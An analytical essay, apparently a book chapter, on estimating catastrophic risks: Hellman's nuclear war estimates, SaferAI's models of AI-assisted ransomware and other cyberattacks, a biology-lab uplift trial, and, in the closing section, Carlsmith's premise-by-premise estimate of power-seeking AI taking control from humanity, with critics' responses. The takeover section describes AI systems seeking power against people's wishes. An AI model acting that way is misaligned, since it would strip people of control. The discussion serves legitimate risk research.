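The power plant is also a poor standard, because its figure of one in a million is a design goal. Reactors have had serious accidents about once in 6,700 reactor-years, close to Hellman's low estimate of 1 in 5,000 per year. Comparing expected deaths is stronger. Hellman thought a full-scale war would probably kill more than a billion people. With one billion deaths, an annual probability of 0.02% means 200,000 expected deaths per year, and 0.5% means five million. Hellman's low estimate would have to be about 1,700 times too high for the true figure to be only 120 expected deaths, which Kent thought no government would accept.

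### Is the low end really low?

Hellman called his range a lower bound because it left out every route to war except a Cuban crisis. Including other routes could only raise the estimated risk, so leaving them out doesn't undermine his argument, as omissions did for the claims that colliders and laboratories were safe. But 0.02% is a lower bound only if the inputs for the Cuban route are not too high, and participants in the 1962 crisis disagreed about the third input. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared he would not live another week. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the odds at about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

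Hellman set aside the two optimists' estimates because of facts they didn't know. American destroyer crews had forced Soviet submarines to surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One submariner later said that his captain had ordered a torpedo armed before others talked him down. Soviet troops in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against the invasion that several of Kennedy's advisers wanted. These are good reasons to think Bundy's 1% was too low, but they don't show that the right figure was at least 10%. Some of the hidden facts were reassuring, such as the Kremlin's instructions barring its commander in Cuba from using any nuclear weapon.

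With Bundy's 1% for the third input and the other low inputs unchanged, the chance of full-scale war falls to 0.002% per year. If the fourth input is also 1%, the chance falls to 0.0002%, which is below the limit from the 1957 report and only twice the goal for a power plant. This combination isn't far-fetched, because someone who thinks leaders are very cautious in a crisis would probably lower both inputs. Even at 0.0002%, the expected number of deaths is 2,000 per year.

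Hellman, by contrast, later raised the low end of his estimate. Hellman (2022) put the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 would escalate to full-scale war above 10%, whereas the two low inputs in his original calculation had given 1%.

### One crisis in fifty years

The estimate is the same whether or not Reagan's threat and the missile defence plan belong on the list of initiating events. The first two inputs are 3/50 and 1/3, and their product is 1/50 because the threes cancel. If Hellman had listed ten events that could have started a crisis, he would have multiplied 10/50 by 1/10 and got the same 2%. The historical part of his estimate is therefore a single crisis in 50 years.

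One event is very little evidence for a rate. If major crises occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% range for something seen once in 50 years runs from about 0.05% to 11% per year. Hellman thought that people could argue for 1% or 4%, but that range is much too narrow. At a rate of 0.05% per year, with the other low inputs, the chance of full-scale war is 0.0005% per year, which equals the limit from the 1957 report.

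He also studied Cuba because a famous crisis had happened there, which would make his rate too high as a forecast for Cuba. This matters less for the total risk, because an equally severe crisis could start over Taiwan or Ukraine, and the world has had at least one such crisis in the period whichever place an analyst picks.

### False alarms and other routes to war

Deterrence can also fail through inadvertent war, in which one side mistakes something harmless for an attack. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* gives the examples of a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction. In 1995, Russian air defences mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile, and aides opened the case containing the nuclear launch codes in front of President Yeltsin.

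Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled this route for the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used fault trees, as Rasmussen's team had for reactors, and treated false alarms as events that occur at random at some average rate. They estimated how often crises and false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch missiles in response. Their median estimate of the annual probability was about 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%.

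The low end matches Hellman's but does not independently confirm it, because the two estimates concern different routes to war and Barrett and colleagues reused part of his analysis. The two low figures also mean different things. Hellman's comes from setting both judged inputs low, while the 2013 figure is the 5th percentile of a distribution, so under that model there is a 5% chance that the true value is lower.

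Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) acknowledge in *Appendix and Supplement* that public data are scarce even for the number of alarms. Leaders' reactions are harder still to estimate, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. An especially important question is whether a leader would ever do so in calm times.

If a convincing false alarm reaches leaders once every ten years, and they would launch in one case out of ten, the risk of a mistaken launch is 1% per year. If they would launch only during a major crisis, again in one case out of ten, the risk is much lower. When such crises last a month and occur once in 50 years, as in Hellman's estimate, a crisis is under way only 1/600 of the time, and the risk falls to about 0.002% per year. This second figure assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, which is probably wrong because forces on alert produce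 more activity for the other side to misread.

The two models together leave out many ways a nuclear war could start. A government could deliberately strike first, or a conventional war could escalate. A weapon could explode by accident in peacetime and look like an attack. These routes are not independent, because an international crisis makes a deliberate strike, escalation and a fatal misreading all more likely.

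### What near misses can show

Hellman treats near misses as early warnings that people wrongly take for proof of safety, as NASA's managers did with the eroded seals on the Shuttle. In his 2020 comments to a National Academies study, he gives the example of Concorde, which had no passenger deaths before its crash in July 2000. By then its tyres had failed 57 times in 83,941 flights, and six of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a burst tyre led to a pierced tank, a fire and the loss of the aircraft. Airlines could have acted on their good data about the first two steps, although nobody could yet measure the last two.

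Near misses can also be evidence of resilience, since something stopped each of them. Simply counting more of them doesn't raise the estimated risk. Suppose there were n near misses in 60 years and none led to war. The rate of near misses is n/60 per year. By the rule of three, the record rules out only chances of war above about 3/n per near miss. The upper limit on the annual risk is then

(n/60) × (3/n) = 3/60 = 5%,

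whether n is 10 or 100. (The rule is only approximate when n is small.) A long list of incidents is alarming only if there is some other reason to think that each came close to war. The submarine incident is a stronger warning than most for this reason, since it may have depended on a few people calming a captain who believed that war had begun.

Historians disagree even about which incidents were dangerous. Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, simulated the release of nuclear weapons at a time when Soviet leaders feared an attack. Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, called it potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War, while the Harvard historian Mark Kramer dismissed such claims as a myth. Bennett says the public list of incidents is also biased and incomplete because many records are secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the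 risk, although case studies can't give a precise estimate.

### Sixty years without a nuclear war

By 2020, Hellman preferred a simpler method. James Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had told him that an order-of-magnitude argument was more suitable for a first estimate and that a detailed analysis could easily hide biases. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), Hellman therefore estimated the annual risk of nuclear war by ruling out powers of ten. He considered 10% too high, because the world would then have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of avoiding nuclear war for 60 years, and 0.1% too low, because that would mean trusting deterrence to last about 1,000 years. That left 1%, or roughly 0.3 to 3%.

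| Constant annual risk | Chance of 60 years without full-scale war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 16% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% |

The table shows that history is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10% but doesn't count against 0.1% or 0.01% at all. Hellman rejects 0.1% only because it seems too optimistic. He reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he asked informally agreed, but this shows only that the intuition is common. His argument against deterrence depends on the low end of the range, where he has the least evidence. He does note that even 0.1% per year would add up to almost a 10% chance of war over a century, which he would still find unacceptable.

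Only survivors can look back, a problem that Tegmark and Bostrom identified for colliders, and this weakens even the evidence against an annual risk of 10%. The size of the effect depends on how many people would survive a war. Suppose a full-scale war would leave half as many people alive to look back, and treat ourselves as a random choice from everyone who might be looking back. At an annual risk of 10%, the chance of finding ourselves in a world without a war rises from 1 in 560 to about 1 in 280, still tiny. If only 1% would be left, the chance rises to about 15%, and the lack of a war so far becomes weak evidence against a 10% risk. For a war that kills one or two billion people out of eight, the correction is small.

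### Old data and a constant rate

Hellman accepted that the risk had varied greatly and peaked in 1962. He used a constant rate for the future because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. Events that could start a crisis like the Cuban one had continued to occur about every 20 years, including after the Cold War, so he saw no sign that the danger had gone.

Nuclear weapons now have better locks. Until 1977, according to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, the secret code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. But other changes may make a crisis harder to manage, and a president today might have less time to decide than Kennedy did. Kennedy had almost a week to think before he told the public about the missiles in Cuba, partly because newspapers agreed to hold the story. George Ball, one of his advisers, said the group would almost certainly have made the wrong decision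 if it had been forced to choose within 48 hours.

The assumption of a constant rate matters most over long periods. At a constant 1% per year, a war is almost certain eventually. But if the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, the total chance of war is only about 25%, however long one waits. Scouras objects in *Reflections* that claims of inevitable catastrophe assume the risk will never decline. This objection weakens the argument from annual risk much less, because if the risk this year is 0.02%, this year's expected deaths are still 200,000, whatever happens later.

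### Compared with what?

Hellman's argument doesn't show that any other policy would be safer, which is its most serious weakness. Supporters of deterrence think it prevents large conventional wars. Suppose, for illustration, that without it there would be a 1% chance per year of a war that killed 50 million people, or 500,000 expected deaths per year. Deterrence would be the better choice if it caused 200,000 expected deaths per year, the low end of Hellman's range, but much the worse one if it caused five million, the high end. The choice would then depend on where in that range the true figure lies, and a rough lower figure would not be enough to settle it.

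Hellman answered that people who call change too risky are assuming that the present policy carries no risk. This is fair, but an unknown risk from deterrence doesn't make the alternatives safe. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that often nobody knows whether a proposal such as reducing arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk. Smaller reforms have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping forces at lower alert part of the time would reduce the risk of inadvertent war, but they wanted to analyze its effect on intentional war further before recommending it.

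Using the low end of Hellman's original range can also change which danger seems to deserve more attention. In 2020 he argued that nuclear war was a greater risk than nuclear terrorism, even if a war killed only 100 million people and a terrorist attack killed a million. Estimates he had cited earlier put the chance of nuclear terrorism at about 10% per year, or 100,000 expected deaths per year. If his later estimate of a 1% annual chance of war is right, the expected deaths from war are a million per year, and his argument holds. At his original low end of 0.02%, they are only 20,000, and terrorism is the greater risk.

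But in 2008 Hellman and his supporters made a much more modest request than disarmament, asking scientists to study the risk in depth and, if the results were bad, to start looking for solutions. His rough figure was probably enough to justify that request, because research costs little compared with 200,000 expected deaths per year and doesn't weaken anyone's defences.

### The study that Congress ordered

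Hellman proposed in *How risky is nuclear optimism?* (2011) that Congress ask the National Academies for a risk analysis of deterrence. Congress required such a study in its defence act for 2020, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory traces it to his proposal. The estimate therefore influenced officials, although they responded by studying methods of analysis rather than changing nuclear strategy.

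The National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking which methods the government used and how the results guided decisions. The examples it collected dealt with different components of the risk of nuclear war and terrorism. Its report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), lists narrower questions that analysts can address, such as how likely a border detector is to pick up radiation or how quickly a material in a weapon degrades. Engineers can test a detector many times, but they can't test a president's behavior in the last hour of a crisis the same way.

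## AI-assisted attacks: risk models with inputs supplied by experts

Researchers can test how well an AI system does some of the tasks an attacker would need to do, but the results don't show how much harm the system will cause. A system that solves hard hacking puzzles adds to the danger only if criminals get access to it, use it against someone and do more damage than they would have done without it. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk calculation.

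Most AI companies still base their safety rules on capabilities. They test each new model against a set capability level and add safeguards if the model reaches it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that such a rule can't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough. Their organisation, SaferAI, has developed a way to calculate the risk itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and the cyber paper applies it to nine kinds of attack.

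### From a test score to an expected loss

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, consisting of a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Split the scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage of an attempt, and the damage a success causes.
3. Estimate each of these inputs for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. This is the baseline.
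4. Choose a measure of AI capability, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The calculation is a product, much like the ones for reactors and influenza laboratories:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

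Dividing the result with AI by the baseline result gives the "uplift", or how many times larger the expected loss becomes.

### A ransomware attack on a medium-sized firm

In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. The baseline column below shows Murray and colleagues' most likely value for each input, with 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets for the first two. The AI column is invented to show how the calculation works.

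| Input | Baseline | Invented value with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 15 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 300 | 1.5 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 75% | 1.25 |
| Running the attackers' software | 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | 65% | 1 |
| Locking the files | 80% | 80% | 1 |
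| Successful attacks per year | about 220 | about 800 | 3.7 |

The five baseline probabilities multiply to 10.9%. The scenario's other stages rarely stop an attack, and the paper puts the overall chance of success at about 10%. About 30% of successful attacks lead to a payment, and the groups aim for about $100,000 each time. On these figures, ransoms alone would come to about $6.6 million a year, and the victims would also pay for repairs.

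Four modest changes raise the number of successful attacks 3.7-fold, without AI having to transform any single stage. If AI made all five stages certain to succeed, the number would rise 9.2-fold. Any larger increase would have to come from more groups or more attempts.

The baseline total is also lower than the mean, because it multiplies most likely values. Murray and colleagues recognise this and fit a distribution to each input before combining them. For quantities such as the number of groups, the mean of their distribution is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits. As a rough check, using the 5th and 95th percentiles as limits gives means of 13.5 groups and 229 attempts. This raises the total from 2,000 to about 3,100 attempts a year, and the number of successes to nearly 340.

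### Where the ten groups came from

Murray and colleagues calculated the figure of ten groups by multiplying other estimates. They assumed that about 700 criminal affiliates rent ransomware from the larger operators, and that 200 of these are groups of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40% of those 200 target firms of this size, and that 40% of the groups targeting such firms use both locked files and stolen data. Finally, they multiplied by the share of ransomware attacks that begin with the kind of break-in the scenario describes, about 29%, and rounded the result from nine to ten.

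Murray and colleagues said the evidence on what share of groups combine the two threats was unclear, and chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Other sources they cite found data theft in 83% or more of ransomware cases. Using 83% would give about 19 groups and nearly double the expected loss.

The range of 1 to 40 comes from setting every uncertain share low and then setting every one high. As with the EPA's stacked assumptions about pollutants, this may make the range wider than its label indicates, unless the individual ranges were too narrow.

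Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from the work that ten people could manage, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the payouts needed to keep a group motivated, and they settled on 200. The two higher figures depend on another input in the same model, the success rate, which they assume is about one in ten. If the true rate were one in 20, both figures would double, but the number of successful attacks they imply would stay the same.

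The figure of 350 may also come from confusing units. Most of the historical rates are three to six successes a year per affiliate, and the paper elsewhere counts a ten-person group as one affiliate. But the calculation treats the rate as three or four successes per person and multiplies it by ten. If the rate applies to whole groups, a 10% success rate implies only 30 to 60 attempts a year. Fouchier and his critics had a similar problem when they counted infections per person and per laboratory.

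A top-down count, however, suggests that the baseline of 220 is at least plausible. According to figures the paper cites, ransomware gangs claimed roughly 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025. About 39% of attacked companies have revenue in the relevant range. Applying that share and the shares of 29% and 40% leaves 330 to 430 attacks a year by groups of all sizes. The baseline may assume too many attempts per group and too few groups, with the two errors offsetting each other.

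### Linking expert guesses to benchmark tasks

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate what AI would change in this scenario, and nine agreed. Each expert estimated ten inputs, including the ransom and the cost of recovery, at five levels of AI capability. They each made 50 estimates this way, then another 50 after a group discussion.

Each level corresponded to a benchmark task. Experts assumed that an AI system could reliably solve that task and all easier ones but usually failed at harder ones, then estimated the input for attackers with full access to that system. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They also wrote down their reasons.

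One benchmark, Cybench, contains puzzles from hacking competitions. The researchers ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The other benchmark, BountyBench, uses real software flaws but has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues had found, a system solved five tasks: the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest of 47. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve exactly those 14. It had actually failed 12 of them and solved three much harder ones. An expert asked about "an AI that can solve task 14" was therefore thinking about a rather different system from the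 one tested.

The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of groups, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

The experts' combined estimate of the total loss was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. A few high estimates can have this effect. If eight experts expected AI to double the loss and one expected a hundredfold increase, the average would be about a 13-fold increase, far more than eight of the nine expected. Whether to use that average depends on how much one trusts the ninth expert's estimate, but the simulation gives every expert equal weight.

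### Language models as stand-in experts

A single scenario took the experts weeks of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the inputs for the other eight. They had it do this in each of five professional roles, such as threat analyst and malware specialist.

In the ransomware scenario, where both sets of estimates exist, the model's probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, so if the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. The actual gap in the total increase in risk was sometimes more than a factor of ten.

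The stand-ins also sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only an easier task, although the first could by definition do everything the second could. In two of the nine scenarios, an attack on large firms and a case of state espionage, their estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 made attackers less dangerous. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The stand-ins' estimates allowed for the possibility that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges tended to be narrower than those in the baseline.

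A narrower range can lower the mean even if the most likely value goes up. The ransomware baseline has a most likely value of ten groups and, on the rough calculation above, a mean of 13.5. If a stand-in gave a most likely value of 11 groups, with a range of 8 to 14, the mean would be 11. AI would appear to reduce the number of groups, even though the stand-in's most likely value was higher than the baseline's.

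SaferAI has run several checks on its estimates. In one, described in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues gave a human reviewer 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who noticed only 37% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. A falsified value is also easier to spot than a plausible one that happens to be wrong.

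In other checks, the language model could tell which Cybench tasks were difficult, generally estimated that more capable AI would help attackers more, and adjusted its estimates sensibly for stronger attackers or defenders. Switching between the two benchmarks changed its estimates for the same AI systems by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks test whether the estimates are consistent but cannot show that they are accurate, because nobody has measured how much a given benchmark score changes the success rate of real criminals.

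### What the numbers help people argue about

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the main benefit is that experts can find out exactly where they disagree.

Experts disagreed, for example, about whether AI would increase the number of groups. Some expected it to bring in new criminals by doing the technical work for them. Others thought skill was not the main barrier, because ransomware operators want affiliates they can trust and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Someone who hears only that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware cannot tell which view the speaker holds. If the first view is right, the number of groups should grow as AI improves, whereas if the second is right, existing groups should become busier or more successful.

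When new evidence arrives, analysts can replace one input, keep the rest, and see whether the change matters. In the invented example, extra groups and extra attempts each account for 31% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and the two improved stages together account for 37%. If AI hardly affects the chance of locking the files, a defender would learn little from a better estimate of that chance. Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that no single input consistently drove the increase.

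Uplift is also less sensitive than total loss to errors in the baseline. Errors in the baseline number of groups or attempts cancel out of the ratio, as the infection rate did in Gryphon's comparison of viruses. Errors in the baseline probabilities cancel only partly, because a stage's success rate limits how much it can improve. If a stage is estimated to succeed 80% of the time, it can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, but if it really succeeds 40% of the time, it can improve by a factor of up to 2.5.

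### Agreement about the inputs, disagreement about the attack

Splitting a scenario into narrow questions can also hide disagreement. Murray and colleagues warn that experts estimating the same small step may imagine it happening in different ways. Suppose two experts agree that AI would raise an attacker's chance of breaking in from 60% to 80%. One thinks AI would discover unknown flaws, and the other thinks it would help weak groups exploit old ones. Prompt software updates would stop the second kind of attack but not the first. Both experts enter 80% in the model, so they may never notice that they disagree about how to defend against the attack.

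The structure also limits experts to changing the values of the inputs. An expert who thinks the greatest danger is an AI agent acting without any criminal group has no input for it. SaferAI counted 560 possible combinations of the attackers, targets and attacks on its lists, many of them implausible, and modelled nine, mostly of kinds that had happened before. Murray and colleagues accepted this bias, reasoning that new kinds of attack would probably make up little of the risk over the following 12 months. That may be reasonable for annual losses from ransomware, but it is a poor basis for estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

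Analysts can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens in some way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues call this term important but set it to zero for simplicity.

These models handle dependence better than many earlier analyses did. Experts estimate the probability of each stage given that the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are used together. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right overall probability if attackers can reach each stage only by completing all the earlier ones, but it may not if they can skip stages.

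The model still leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their success rate. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the number of groups at ten, with a 10% success rate, or to raise it to 30, with a 20% success rate. Multiplying the averages, 20 groups and 15%, gives three successes per round of attempts. The true average is 3.5, about 17% higher, because the success rate is higher when there are more groups. In this example, the error is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

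Rare disasters are harder to include. The experts estimate a range for average damage, and an expert thinking of a typical victim may leave out an attack that spreads to thousands of firms. If one successful attack in 10,000 caused $1 billion of damage, such attacks would add about $22 million a year to the baseline loss, more than three times as much as the ransoms. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these cases separately.

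Other assumptions make the estimated risk too high. In the model, attackers have full access to the AI system, its safeguards have no effect, and defenders don't improve. Since some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, it can't serve as an upper bound, which a claim of safety would require, or as a lower bound, which Hellman wanted for his argument against deterrence.

### Searching for scenarios before estimating them

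Jackson and colleagues describe how Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the reactor study, to AI. This approach starts with a wider search for harms. Assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They also consider harm from incompetence, which a list of dangerous capabilities would miss.

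Murray and colleagues object that this search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. It also uses much coarser numbers, placing each likelihood in a band that covers one or more powers of ten. The suggested formula is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

If an assessor can place each of the three probabilities only within a tenfold band, the product could fall anywhere in a thousandfold range. That range is too wide for pricing insurance, but it doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Assessors could also combine the two methods, using the broad search to choose scenarios and the detailed models to estimate the risk from the few that look worst.

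### One input tested: novices in a biology laboratory

Of the inputs to these models, many researchers worry most about whether AI could help someone without training make a biological weapon. Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has tried to convert tests of this ability into estimates of harm. Murray and colleagues describe his work, including a report with John Halstead, as starting from a hypothetical study in which AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would raise the probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic.

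In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that provides some evidence about this kind of input. They had 153 novices attempt biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 language models and some without. On the main outcome, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The result gives no sign that AI helped, but there were only nine successes in total, so the estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for the effect between roughly a ten-percentage-point decrease in the success rate and a seven-point increase. The trial is therefore evidence against an increase as large as the one in Righetti's example, at least for these people, these tasks and these models. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of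 this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

In an analysis they chose after the trial, the researchers also estimated that success with AI was 1.4 times the baseline, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result points in the opposite direction, but the two don't conflict, because both are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or some harm.

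Suppose that in a risk model the baseline chance of a biological attack is 1 in 10,000 per year, an attack would kill a million people, and AI changes only the chance that a novice succeeds. The baseline is then 100 expected deaths a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 40 expected deaths a year. At the ends of the interval, it prevents 26 or adds 162. The trial has narrowed this input to a factor of less than four, which is much better than most inputs in this field, but it hasn't settled whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

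The range widens again if the multiplier applies to several steps. If an attacker needed to complete three steps and AI changed the chance of each by the same unknown factor, the total effect would be 1.4 cubed, or 2.7, with an interval from 0.4 to 18.

Murray and colleagues point out that trials of this kind apply to particular models and go out of date quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted in 2025. Later models may know more, notice a novice's mistakes more reliably, or explain practical work better. An analyst who applies the trial's result unchanged to a 2026 model is assuming that such improvements don't matter. The analyst could instead multiply the result by a factor for progress since mid-2025, but that factor would be another assumed input, and it could easily affect the estimate more than the trial does.

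Unlike the trial, benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, and researchers can also ask experts about capabilities that don't yet exist. But the experts have to guess how a benchmark score translates into a novice's success, which the trial measured directly. Occasionally repeating a small trial would at least show whether their guesses were moving in the right direction.

### The law asks for an estimate but not a method

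The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model severe risks from their systems, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Developers must also set criteria for deciding which risks to accept. California's SB 53 also calls for leading developers to assess risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, both leave the method largely undefined. The European code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but specialists don't agree on what that is.

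Aviation has a more definite rule. Murray and colleagues cite the American requirement that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators could set a similar limit on expected harm from AI. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. For now, that comparison would depend on estimates that the SaferAI researchers themselves advise against using for decisions. A regulator who relied on them could approve or reject the same system depending on whether humans or a language model had supplied the estimates.

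In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts on what the field still has to work out. The open questions they listed included how to tell whether a risk model is any good, who should do this validation, and how to keep track of a model's assumptions as AI changes. They did not try to answer these questions, but they argued that progress would need independent evaluation and institutions able to keep the models up to date.

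Analysts could eventually test models of cyberattack risk against recorded losses. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, analysts should review the model. The test would be rough, since victims often hide attacks, ransom payments vary widely from year to year, and better defences could cancel out the effect of AI. Models of biological attacks that kill millions can't be tested this way. If AI raised the annual chance of such an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 99% chance of seeing none in the next ten years.

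## AI takeover: multiplying the steps of an argument

SaferAI assumes in its models that a person is behind every attack. Another worry is that AI systems might take power from people on their own, and an estimate of that risk can't be tested against past losses. The best-known estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who released a report on the subject in April 2021 while working for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he splits the case for a takeover by 2070 into six premises and multiplies their probabilities.

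### Six premises and a product of 5%

Each probability in the second column assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last two columns shift each of Carlsmith's figures by 15 percentage points, with the highest capped at 99%.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% | 50% | 80% |
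| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
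| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.8%** | **18%** |

Carlsmith gave reasons for these figures, but all six are assumed inputs. He kept the third premise at 40% partly because training might remove much of the tendency to seek power and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He put the fourth at 65% because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, but expected some developers to be careless and governments to coordinate badly. For the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from humanity losing control of the world. He admitted he had not thought much about the sixth.

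He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and gave them mainly because a phrase such as "significant risk" would have been less informative. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not give new probabilities for the premises.

### How far the product moves

Raising the probability of every premise by 15 points gives a result about 22 times as high as lowering every probability by 15 points. With changes of 10 points, the results are 12.5% and 1.6%, which still differ by a factor of nearly eight, although few people would notice a 10-point difference in a guess about 2070. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

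Much of his doubt was about whether anyone would build such systems at all. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises and accepts the other four figures gets 9.9%.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%. These figures differ by a factor of almost four million. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his result would have been 32,000 times higher.

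*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains part of this disagreement. The case for expecting a takeover relies on the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad argues that the case needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. If he is right, Carlsmith's middle premises lack the support they need, which is a good reason to assign them lower probabilities. But an unproven premise can still be true, so the criticism does not justify 0.1% in particular.

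### Does a long list push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for decades, thinks that estimates of this form come out too low. In *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, he cites an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Silver could reasonably have thought Trump a long shot in August, but Yudkowsky faults him for not considering what the world would look like if Trump had already passed four stages.

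Reluctance to give high probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose an event needs ten steps, and each really has a 95% chance, given the ones before. The event then has a 60% chance. A forecaster who gives each step 80%, because anything higher seems overconfident, gets 11%. Splitting the same event into 20 steps and giving each 80% would lower the answer further.

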